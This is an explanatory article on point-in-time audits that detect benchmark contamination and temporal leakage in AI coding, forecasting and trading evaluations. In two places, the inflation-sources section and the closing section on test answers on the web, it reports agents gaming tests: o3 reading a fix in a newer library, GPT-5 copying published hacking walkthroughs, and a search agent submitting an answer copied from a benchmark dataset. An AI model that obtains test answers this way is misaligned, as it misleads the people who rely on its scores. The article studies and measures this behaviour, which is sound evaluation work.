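# Point-in-time audits of AI systems: detecting benchmark contamination and inflated results

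## What a point-in-time audit tests

A point-in-time audit retests a reported AI result, allowing the system to use only information available on a stated date. It is meant to separate ability from information that nobody could have had at the time. Researchers have run such audits mainly on coding tests, forecasting tests and AI systems that trade in financial markets.

By February 2026, for example, the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can repair software, had reached 80.9%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and passes if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. At face value, the best model can repair about four in five such bugs. But the projects are public and many developers train models on public code, so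 the model may have seen the repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI, which had put the benchmark together in 2024, stopped publishing scores on it but gave no estimate of how many of the 80.9 points came from memory.

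The same analysis also found a fault that lowers scores. Of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, 59.4% had material defects, mostly tests that reject working repairs. Bad tests can also make leaked knowledge more useful. One task's hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the project concerned, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A programmer with only the description would probably have failed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

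### The basic terms

A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. Benchmark results matter a lot in AI. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to a single 2012 result on an image benchmark called ImageNet.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The training cutoff is the approximate date on which, according to the model's developer, that data ends. The as-of date is the date whose state of knowledge the tester wants to reproduce. For a SWE-bench task, it falls just before the software's developers fixed the bug, which may be years before the model's training cutoff. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the as-of date reaches the system, whether through training, search, files or stored memory.

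A backtest evaluates a system on past events whose outcomes the tester already knows. In a prospective test, the tester puts questions to the system before the answers exist, waits for events to settle them, then scores the responses. Paleka, Goel and colleagues regard this as the gold standard for forecasting in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The wait can last months or years, which is why most researchers backtest.

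A test on held-out data can look prospective even when the data cover a period that had already passed when the researchers made their choices. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Point-in-Time Audit Before Alpha*, set aside 146 days of bitcoin futures data as a holdout and opened them once, after fixing every choice about their trading rules. Because the 146 days had passed before the team fixed its rules, the team called them a "one-time historical holdout" and did not claim a prospective test.

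### Four sources of inflation

Inflation is the part of a measured score that comes from leaked information rather than ability. It has four main sources: answers in the training data, answers the system accesses during the test, stored system state built from later data, and reporting the best of many attempts.

The most familiar problem is test answers in the training data. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of a SWE-bench task, the model wrote out details of the task and its fix, including line numbers. Market history also leaks into training data. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 share index with an error below 1% for dates inside its training window, but was badly wrong on later dates. However, contamination does not always raise a score. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports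 complete leakage of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the developers' data. The model trained on decontaminated data still did better on GSM8K, likely because the leaked copies had a different format from the test.

A system can also find answers during the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its own test logs for this in late 2025. On two of 498 SWE-bench tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the solution there. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 downloaded published walkthroughs and copied the secret string that counts as the answer. CAISI points out that this can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so choosing recent items does not prevent it.

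CAISI found few successful cases. The problem is larger for research agents, which are built to search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the web had answers to nearly a quarter of the questions it used from MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark that exam-preparation sites have copied widely. The largest inflation it measured was 4%, on biology and chemistry questions from a harder test.

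Carelessly dated input data can leak future information into a test without any search. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang (2026) tested a simple rule, with no AI, that buys a share for a day after a headline reports good earnings or a raised outlook and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.067% when healigned them by time of publication and traded at the next opening. The profit came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. A headline from 16:05 has the same date as the 16:00 closing price, so the first version of the test traded on news that hadn't been published yet.

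Stored system state is easier to overlook. Many search systems keep a memory of past queries and use it to rank new results. A tester who restores the old document collection but leaves the current memory in place is testing a system that never existed. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect. They froze the documents and the index and ran each query with two memories, one limited to earlier queries and one that drew on the full log, including later queries. The fuller memory raised recall (the share of the wanted tables and passages that appear in the first 100 results) by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points across 12 settings. But this kind of memory made the search worse than having no memory. The later entries made that loss look a third to a half smaller, which would have misled an engineer deciding whether to keep the feature.

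Reporting only the best of many attempts can inflate results even if no later information leaks into the system, because the tester picks the winner after seeing the outcomes. If ten trading strategies have no skill and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Real trading tests can produce good results by chance. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. Zeng and colleagues tried their selection procedure on ten price series that contained no real signal, and the rate of false passes averaged 29.1%. An audit that screened out five known kinds of timing error cut this to 6.25%, which still lets through a fair number of worthless rules for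 anyone who tests hundreds.

### How leaked items move a score

Where leakage affects particular test items, simple arithmetic connects it to the score. Let f be the share of items that leaked. Then:

observed accuracy = f × accuracy on leaked items + (1 − f) × accuracy on clean items

Suppose 10% of the items leaked (f = 0.1), and the model gets 100% of the leaked items right and 60% of the clean ones. Its observed accuracy is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%. If 60% is the score it would have gotten without the leak, the inflation is 4 points. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) use the same difference, the score on the full benchmark minus the score on its clean part, in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* and call it the estimated performance gain.

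The gain in score equals f, the fraction of test items that leaked, multiplied by the gap between the model's accuracy on leaked items and its accuracy on clean ones. If 10% of items leaked, a model that gets 95% of clean items right can gain at most half a point. Where leaked copies do not help the model, as with GSM8K in *Olmo 3*, the score is not inflated, however large f is.

The 4-point figure is also correct only if the leaked items were no easier than the rest. If the model would have solved 80% of the leaked items unaided, its score without the leak would have been 62%, and the inflation was 2 points. Failing to detect leaked items also lowers the estimate. On a test of 100 items, an auditor who detects only five of the ten leaked ones counts the other five as clean. The supposedly clean part then has 59 right answers out of 95, or 62.1%, and the estimated gain shrinks to 1.9 points.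 Singh and colleagues, who compared contamination detection methods on 13 benchmarks and seven models, think such misses are the likely reason many model releases have understated the effect.

The formula does not cover the best-of-many problem, where luck affects the whole result and there is no set of leaked items to remove.

### The origin of the term in financial data

The term "point-in-time" comes from financial databases. Companies revise their published figures, and an ordinary database keeps only the latest version, so a researcher who tests an investment rule on old data may be using numbers that no investor had seen at the time. *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (Breitschwerdt, 2015) defines point-in-time data as data that show when information became known and exactly what people knew then.

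Breitschwerdt's main example is the German company Siemens, whose 2012 financial year ended on 30 September. On 8 November 2012 Siemens announced an operating income of 7,044 million euros. The audited report of 28 November gave 6,929 million. A year later the company restated the figure as 6,372 million, almost 10% below the first announcement. An ordinary database queried in September 2014 for the value known in mid-November 2012 would have returned 6,372 million, although investors at that time had the 7,044 million figure. The usual remedy was to assume a reporting delay, for example 45 days, which gets the timing roughly right but still returns the wrong figure.

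Of more than 5,500 companies in Breitschwerdt's sample, 78% had restated their audited annual revenue at least once within 400 days. *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data* (Banz and Breen, 1986) found that portfolio returns differed significantly between a standard database and one free of such hindsight. Data vendors eventually sold point-in-time databases to address the problem. Global Custodian's undated launch notice, *Standard & Poor's Compustat Enriches Analytics Of Investment Landscape With Precise Data Picture*, advertises a "Point-In-Time" database that holds original and restated figures side by side, with observation dates from December 1986 onward.

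Both of Breitschwerdt's questions also apply to AI audits. But while a database vendor can restore an old figure to its place in a table, it is hard to remove a later fact from a trained model.

### Clean by membership and clean by date

Researchers use "clean" in two senses. In the first, an item is clean if neither it nor a close copy is in the training data. Singh and colleagues use this sense when they search training text for strings that overlap with test items. Keeping test items secret can also keep them clean in this sense. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme, which began in July 2026, tests models on sequestered data. This sense naturally suits exam questions and mathematics problems, whose answers do not depend on when someone asks.

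For a forecasting question, the date when events settled the answer matters more than whether the question appears in the training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023. If the as-of date is January 2023 and the model's training cutoff is in mid-2024, the training data includes eighteen months of economic news that reveals the answer, even if the question itself appears nowhere in it. A search for matching text would then pass the question as clean. Under the paper's criterion, a question is open to leakage if events settled it between the as-of date and the training cutoff, and clean if they settled it after the cutoff.

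The difference between a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff includes recency, the model's legitimate advantage on questions dated close to the cutoff, as well as any inflation.

### Two kinds of null result

An audit that "finds nothing" may have found no inflation or no advantage. Finding no inflation means finding no sign that leaked information raised the score. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage, at the cutoffs they tested, in five models whose better performance on older questions had looked suspicious. This gives limited support to the reported scores.

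A no-advantage result is unfavourable to the system because its claimed superiority does not appear once the auditor applies the controls. Zeng and colleagues gave an adaptive search agent (a deterministic program, not a language model) and a random search the same budget of 1,000 valid trading rules each. Both produced 39 rules that passed the checks on validation data. The tie counts against the agent's search method, but it does not measure how much leakage had raised any score.

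Either result can occur without the other. A trading agent may do no better than chance even if it saw no information it shouldn't have. A model can also lose points in an audit and keep its lead. The model in the worked example drops from 64% to 60%, which still beats a rival whose clean score is 55%.

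## Fixing the dates and choosing test items the system cannot have seen

Before running any tests, an auditor records the exact claim, the version of the system, the as-of date, the scoring rule and the analysis plan, then locks the record so that nobody can change it after seeing the results.

The claim has to be specific enough that the results could prove it false, such as "This model's mean Brier score on these 300 questions is lower than the human crowd's" rather than "This model is good at forecasting." The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

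A model's name does not fully identify the system. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) measured how much showing a model the historical date changes its economic predictions. Each model received monthly economic data with and without the date, and Jia checked how much more pessimistic its predictions were for crisis months than for calm ones. Showing the date to one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, widened that gap by 19.3 percentage points when the model ran at 8-bit numerical precision. At 16 bits, the date widened it by 5.6 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Jia therefore records the precision, the reasoning setting and whether search tools were off. Because developers edit their pages about training cutoffs, Jia also records the date each page was read.

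For an agent, the record also needs to include the scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which left the scaffold out.

Small scoring choices can also change results. Jia's scoring program at first rejected answers that contained a stray comma. Accepting them recovered 100 answers from one model and moved its measured effect by 5.8 points. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing forecasters on past events, fixes ten items before each run, including the question set, the limits on steps and searches, and the program that reads the answers. It also logs every excluded question with the reason, which makes it harder to drop awkward questions without anyone noticing.

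Auditors usually lock a file by computing a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Jia used some models to develop the test protocol, then hashed the protocol before running any others. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but readers also need evidence of its date, such as a copy in an outside archive.

Researchers can still change a locked plan if readers can see the change. Zeng and colleagues first required 365 consecutive days on which four series of bitcoin futures data were all complete. The longest run was just under 305 days. They published that failure and relaxed the rule before looking at their holdout data.

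### Why a stated training cutoff is weak evidence

The auditor chooses the as-of date, but the training cutoff comes from the developer. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish the cutoff to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not as a guarantee for people who need to keep test data separate from training data. The cutoff may also cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further on newer material, such as people's ratings of its answers.

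Paleka and colleagues' main example is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then stated in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, that its cutoff was November 2023. The model now gave the correct date of 15 November, which had not been made public until 8 November. The researchers caution in a footnote that they cannot confirm a leak, because the press had already discussed a possible November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

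The system prompt can also contain facts from after the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported prompt from Anthropic's Claude app that included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. An auditor who tests through the app would be testing the model with that information already supplied.

Some developers now disclose more than one date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra but says it collected some training data as late as 6 August. Both examples come from *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which compared such statements with the models' actual knowledge.

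A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which its answers show knowledge of events. Researchers estimate it by asking about dated facts and looking for the point where the answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. Jia gave models only a date, asked 20 times which way the market had moved, and found the month after which their recall collapsed. Li and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted a curve that stays high, declines and then stays low, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary.

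| Model | Stated cutoff | Effective cutoff | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | Jia |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | Jia |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
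| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

Most measured cutoffs in the two earlier studies fall before the stated ones. Of the seven models for which Jia had both dates, five had measured cutoffs three to eight months before the stated ones, one had matching dates, and one had a measured cutoff a month after the stated one. The two OpenAI models that Li and colleagues tested are more worrying for an auditor because they contained information about events after their stated cutoffs.

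An early effective cutoff does not make later test items safe, because it marks only where a model's knowledge becomes thin. The model may still retain individual facts from later months. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, by Anthropic's own disclosure, runs five months past the date at which Li and colleagues found its knowledge had dropped.

A single cutoff date can also oversimplify what a model knows. Claude Sonnet 4's average score on Pęzik and colleagues' questions fell from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 at February 2023, then to 0.05 at December 2024. The researchers suggest that separate stages of training may explain the two drops. The cutoff can also vary by subject. Li and colleagues put Claude Haiku 5.5's at March 2026 for the paths of market prices and at August 2026 for economic and political news, although the August date is at the edge of what their method could detect.

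The estimates are rough. When Li and colleagues repeated their procedure on resampled questions, the middle 90% of the dates for Claude Haiku 4.5 ran from July 2024 to April 2025. Jia's earlier date falls well within that range.

Asking a model for its cutoff is no substitute for measuring it. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before the measured one. A refusal to answer is also not evidence that the model lacks the information. On questions from January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra chose "I don't know" 96.4% of the time when Li and colleagues allowed that answer. When it had to pick one of the four options, it got 53.8% right, more than twice the rate of random guessing.

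### A buffer or the release date

Paleka and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to leave a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff and use only later items. This is simple, but it is hard to know how long the buffer should be. Three months would have been too short for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose knowledge did not fall to its low level until four months after the stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, a three-month buffer would have ended a week before OpenAI collected the last disclosed training data.

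The second remedy is to use only items from after the model's release. A model cannot have trained on text written after its developer stopped changing its weights, the numbers that training sets. If the weights are public, an auditor can keep a copy and be sure they haven't changed. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the auditor has to trust the developer not to change them. Paleka and colleagues believe the vast majority of providers don't change a named version after release, but Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date a less reliable cutoff for such models. The auditor also needs to control the system prompt, which a developer can update at any time.

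Counting from the release date is safer but leaves fewer items. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so an auditor working in early December has about seven months of events to draw on after the stated cutoff, but only three after the release. The shorter period also rules out long-range forecasts. Paleka and colleagues found that the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, so a buffer of a few months after the cutoff may reach the release date anyway.

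Ma and colleagues turn the dates into a rule for admitting each question:

training cutoff ≤ as-of date < date the answer becomes known

Ma and colleagues' rule is stricter than Zhang and Stadie's criterion, which requires only that events settle the question after the cutoff. Suppose a model's training ends on 1 April, the as-of date is 1 March and events settle the question on 1 May. The model can't have seen the answer, but its training data includes a month of news that a forecaster on 1 March would not have had. Ma and colleagues would exclude the question. Their rule uses the stated cutoff as a proxy for the true one. A cautious auditor can use the model's release date instead.

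The auditor has to apply the rule to each model separately. Jia asked models to date economic data whose dates had been removed, and treated the same 16 months as the post-cutoff period for every model. One model dated 11 of those months correctly, but it had knowledge of more than half of the period. In the eight months after its own measured cutoff, it dated only three correctly.

### Event time, publication time and availability time

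The information the auditor gives the system also needs dates, and each fact needs more than one. The table shows three dates, with an invented example.

| Timestamp | Meaning | Example: inflation in March |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | When the event happened, or the period a figure describes | 1–31 March |
| Publication time | When the source released the information | 10 April, 08:30 |
| Availability time | When the system could first have used it | 10 April, 08:31 |

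Suppose the as-of date is 5 April and the question is whether inflation in March was above 3%. The March figure is published after 5 April, but the database dates it "March". If the auditor keeps every row dated before 5 April, the system can read the answer. Filtering by the date each figure became available removes it.

Zeng and colleagues applied this rule throughout their trading data, so each decision could use only records available at the time. They treated the price summary for each five-minute interval as available one millisecond after the interval closed. Holders of these futures contracts make regular payments to one another, called funding. The archive did not record when the exchange published the funding amounts, so the team assumed a delay of five minutes. Delays of 0, 10 or 15 minutes left the same 727 usable days, though the team did not test whether they would have changed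 the trading results. The team excluded data on the number of outstanding contracts because they could not verify when the data had become public.

Li and colleagues assign each question to the month in which the fact became public, so economic data for September can appear in October's questions. They acknowledge that some facts may have circulated earlier through professional channels.

Answers also go out of date. A benchmark released in 2023 gives China as the answer to which country has the most people, but by 2025 the answer was India. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked questions whose answers change over time in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of these questions had outdated answers, although the team's automated look-up was right only about 90% of the time. For an audit, the correct answer is the one that was true on the date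 the question refers to, so updating answers to today's facts can introduce errors into a test whose questions refer to 2022.

### Where unseen items come from

Prospective tests give the strongest protection. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds questions to a bank every night. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. A program writes the others from databases, for example by asking whether protests in a given country will increase. Every two weeks the system draws 1,000 questions, which AI teams receive 24 hours before the deadline. Each database question asks for forecasts at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years.

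The main drawback is the wait for answers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly database questions with short horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI forecasts, but short-range questions will be the first to be scored in any test whose answers are not yet known.

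Before a market question resolves, ForecastBench can score a system's forecast by comparing it with the crowd's forecast from the previous day. Paleka and colleagues object that a system could get an excellent provisional score by copying the crowd's forecast. They would rather measure how much a system improves on the crowd.

Prospective questions are also hard to reuse. Once the answers are known, a newer model can't take the same test under the same conditions. If it does better on a later round, the model may have improved or the questions may have been easier. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the correction that ForecastBench uses:

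adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For database questions, the difficulty estimate is based on how all the competing systems scored. If a system scores 0.30 on a question with a difficulty of 0.28, and the average difficulty is 0.20, its adjusted score is 0.22. The raw score is worse than the score for always answering 50%, but mostly because the question was hard.

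Testers can avoid the wait by using new problems that other people have already written. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contest sites such as LeetCode and records when each one appeared, so a tester can score a model only on problems newer than its cutoff. This takes little work because the contest organisers supply both the problems and the tests. The main bias is toward short, self-contained puzzles, which differ from most software work.

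New exam questions and coding problems may also overlap with material already in the training data, as Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AntiLeakBench*. They instead build questions from facts that changed after a model's cutoff. A program searches for these changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates. It checks that the new value differs from the old one, finds a later version of the relevant Wikipedia article and writes a question about the change. Since no person has to write or label the items, updates cost little. Human checkers found the answers correct for about 97% of the items they reviewed.

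Wu and colleagues' main example is Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. Wikidata dates the move to 15 July 2023, so the program would treat it as absent from the training data of any model with an earlier cutoff. But Messi had announced it on 7 June. A model with a cutoff at the end of June could have been trained on the news, and the program would miss this because it uses the date of the event when it needs the date of publication. Wu and colleagues call their items "strictly contamination-free", which is too strong for changes that people announce in advance. The method also tests only factual questions, usually with the relevant article supplied, so a good score mostly reflects reading and reasoning over a text.

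Auditors can also write a new test that closely matches an old one. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for the GSM8K mathematics problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The team matched the two tests on features such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people solved the problems. A model that had learned to do this kind of mathematics should have scored about the same on both. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new test, while many of the leading models of the time showed little difference.

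Those models are now obsolete, but the design is still useful because it compares old and new items of the same kind. People have to write the new items, and the main risk is that the two tests differ in difficulty. If the twin is slightly harder, even a model that never saw the old test will score lower on the twin, and the auditor may mistake that drop for inflation.

Private test sets, such as the sequestered data in NIST's programme, can use any type of question and stay useful for longer. But outsiders can't check the items, so defects like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified could go unnoticed, and readers can't tell whether the owner chose an unusual mix of questions. Testing a model on its developer's servers also sends the questions to the developer, so the set may not stay private after its first use.

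Difficulty can drift in any test that keeps adding items. Li and colleagues measured this by giving their questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, all released before the months in question. If difficulty had stayed constant, these models should have done about equally badly throughout, but their average accuracy was 3.3 to 4.5 percentage points lower in the last four months than in the first four, depending on the period. In one of these periods, the older models lost 3.9 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 10.1, so harder questions could account for more than a third of Gemini's apparent loss. They could explain only a small part of GPT-5.6 Sol's 46.8-point loss.

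### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest question can reveal its own answer even to a model that knows nothing about later events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A yes could not be confirmed before 2026, when she would have turned 100, so if a tester includes the question in a 2025 backtest because its answer is known, the answer must be no.

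The same thing happens with questions that have distant deadlines. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The question could not resolve to "no" until 2036, so it can only be in the dataset if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

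These shares can matter when competitors' scores are close. If a forecaster would otherwise answer 50% on every such question, getting them all right lowers the mean Brier score by 0.25 × 3.8%, or about 0.01, on the first dataset and by 0.025 on the second. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) reports ForecastBench results using the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%, which converts to a difference of about 0.017 in Brier score. The datasets are different, but giveaway questions could produce a gap of that size.

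Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different problem. News covers things that happen, so a very specific question is likely to have the answer yes. One question in Daily Oracle, a dataset built from daily news, asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. This method also misses questions that a forecaster could reasonably have been asked a year earlier. For example, a company that closes down disappears from the news, so a tester who writes questions from later articles is unlikely to ask about its revenue.

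To see how much these patterns reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any documents. They report accuracy of over 80% on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions in the main text, and up to 80% on the four-option questions in the appendix, where guessing would get 25%. Either result is far too high for a model with no relevant information. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the model's accuracy was only 55% and 59%.

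Paleka and colleagues do not have proof that real forecasting systems have used these shortcuts. Still, an auditor can remove most of the early-resolution problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. That rule would exclude the Queen Elizabeth and Sudan questions. For questions based on news, Daily Oracle added similar questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that many were still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. Running a weak model on the questions before the audit is an easy check. If the model does much better than chance, the wording is giving away answers.

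## Keeping later information out while the test runs

Once the test items are final, the auditor has to control what the system can access during the test. Forecasting agents search the web, coding agents work inside a copy of the project they are repairing, and some systems store earlier queries. The model may also reproduce outcomes that were in its training data.

### Search engines with a date filter

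Most backtests of forecasting systems allow web search but limit it to pages from before the as-of date, often with the search engine's own date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well such filters work. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions and set the filter to the day each question opened. Google returned 38,879 pages. DuckDuckGo returned 34,454 pages, with usable results for 389 questions.

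The team then had the model gpt-oss-120b score every page from 0 (nothing useful from after the as-of date) to 4 (the page gives the answer). About a third of the pages from each engine contained some later information.

| Questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major later information | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

The scoring is good but not exact. On 134 pages that people also labelled, the model's score matched the human label 76% of the time, counting scores of 0 and 1 as the same.

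Later information got past the filters in four ways. Most obviously, people update pages. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Sidebars can also contain newer information. The same question brought up a 2016 article whose text was harmless, but whose sidebar listed a related article about a launch in December 2023. Some pages give the wrong date. One gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so a program that checks the stated date would have accepted it. Finally, a page can reveal the answer by leaving something out. For a question about a war between the US and Iran by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

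El Lahib and colleagues tested how much this matters for forecasts by giving gpt-oss-120b different selections of the Google pages for 93 yes-or-no questions. All the questions were from 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

| Pages given to the model | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major later information or the answer | 0.108 |

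The abstract gives the last two figures as 0.24 and 0.10. With clean pages, the model barely beat the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, so search seemed useful only because of the leaks. The improvement is larger than a typical backtest would show, because the team chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer. In the leaked condition, the model also saw only leaked pages, while a real system would see a mixture of leaked and clean ones.

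A recent as-of date reduces the problem, because pages have had less time to change, but many pages still contain later information. The share was over 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022 and about 27% for questions from 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching frozen copies of web pages instead, although they did not test this. A team called FutureSearch stored pages before events settled its questions, but ranked them using live Google results, so today's rankings could still affect what the forecaster reads. Frozen collections also become outdated, because a model with a later training cutoff needs newer questions and the tester has to collect pages for those too.

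### Filtering the text of search results

OracleProto, the framework by Ma and colleagues, keeps live search but filters the results. The search tool applies a date limit that the forecasting model cannot change. A second model then checks each result and removes it if it contains information from after the as-of date. This second model is not given the question or the answer, so it can't filter results according to which answer they support.

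Ma and colleagues tested four models on 300 questions under three conditions, with scores from 0 to 100. GLM-5 scored 45 without search, 56 using search with both the date limit and the text filter, and 72 using search with the date limit alone. Across the four models, removing the text filter raised scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points. The best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test were only 11 points apart, so a poor filter could easily affect scores more than the choice of model.

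Some of those extra points came from legitimate information. The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and those it removed included published schedules of coming events and pages that mixed later facts with useful older material.

Clean search results helped in Ma and colleagues' experiment, by 10.65 to 18.56 points over no search, but not in El Lahib and colleagues'. This is likely because Ma and colleagues allowed material up to the day before the recorded resolution date, while El Lahib and colleagues stopped at the day the question opened, which could be years earlier.

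To measure what the filter had missed, Ma and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed it. GPT 6.1 Sol flagged 137 of them (1.37%) for stating facts from after the as-of date. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results that the model had not flagged.

The human check shows that the flagged leaks were real and that missed ones are rare, but it doesn't rule out missed leaks. It found none in a random 1,000 unflagged results, so at 95% confidence the miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. That would mean about 30 more leaks among the 9,863 unflagged results, and a total rate of nearly 1.7%. Ma and colleagues also didn't measure the leak rate in the same sample before filtering, so the 1.37% doesn't show how much leakage the filter removed.

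The leak rate is higher per forecast than per result because, in the four-model comparison, about seven results per forecast passed the filter. If leaks were spread evenly and independently, 1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁷, or about 9%, of forecasts would have at least one leaked result. The true share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster on particular questions. Many leaked facts will also be irrelevant to the answer.

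A text filter also can't correct a wrong date in the question. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The question's recorded resolution date was 8 June, so the system could use anything published through 7 June, but a report with the result came out that day. GPT-5.3 Codex on its low reasoning setting found the report and got all three drivers right in every trial. On its default setting, it didn't search and scored zero.

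### Test answers on the web

Search agents can also find the test itself, because benchmark developers publish their questions and answers and third parties upload more copies. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI logged every source that three Perplexity search agents retrieved, then checked those sources for copies on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents found copies with answers for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. The share was about 1% for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% for GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In one log, the agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead.

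Blocking Hugging Face cut accuracy on the affected questions by about 15 percentage points. Those questions make up 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the effect on the overall score is only about half a point (3.4% × 15). Han and colleagues argue that leaks on 3% of questions can decide close comparisons between models. They mention the 2.2-point lead of OpenAI's o3 over o4-mini, but a half-point change would not have reversed that lead.

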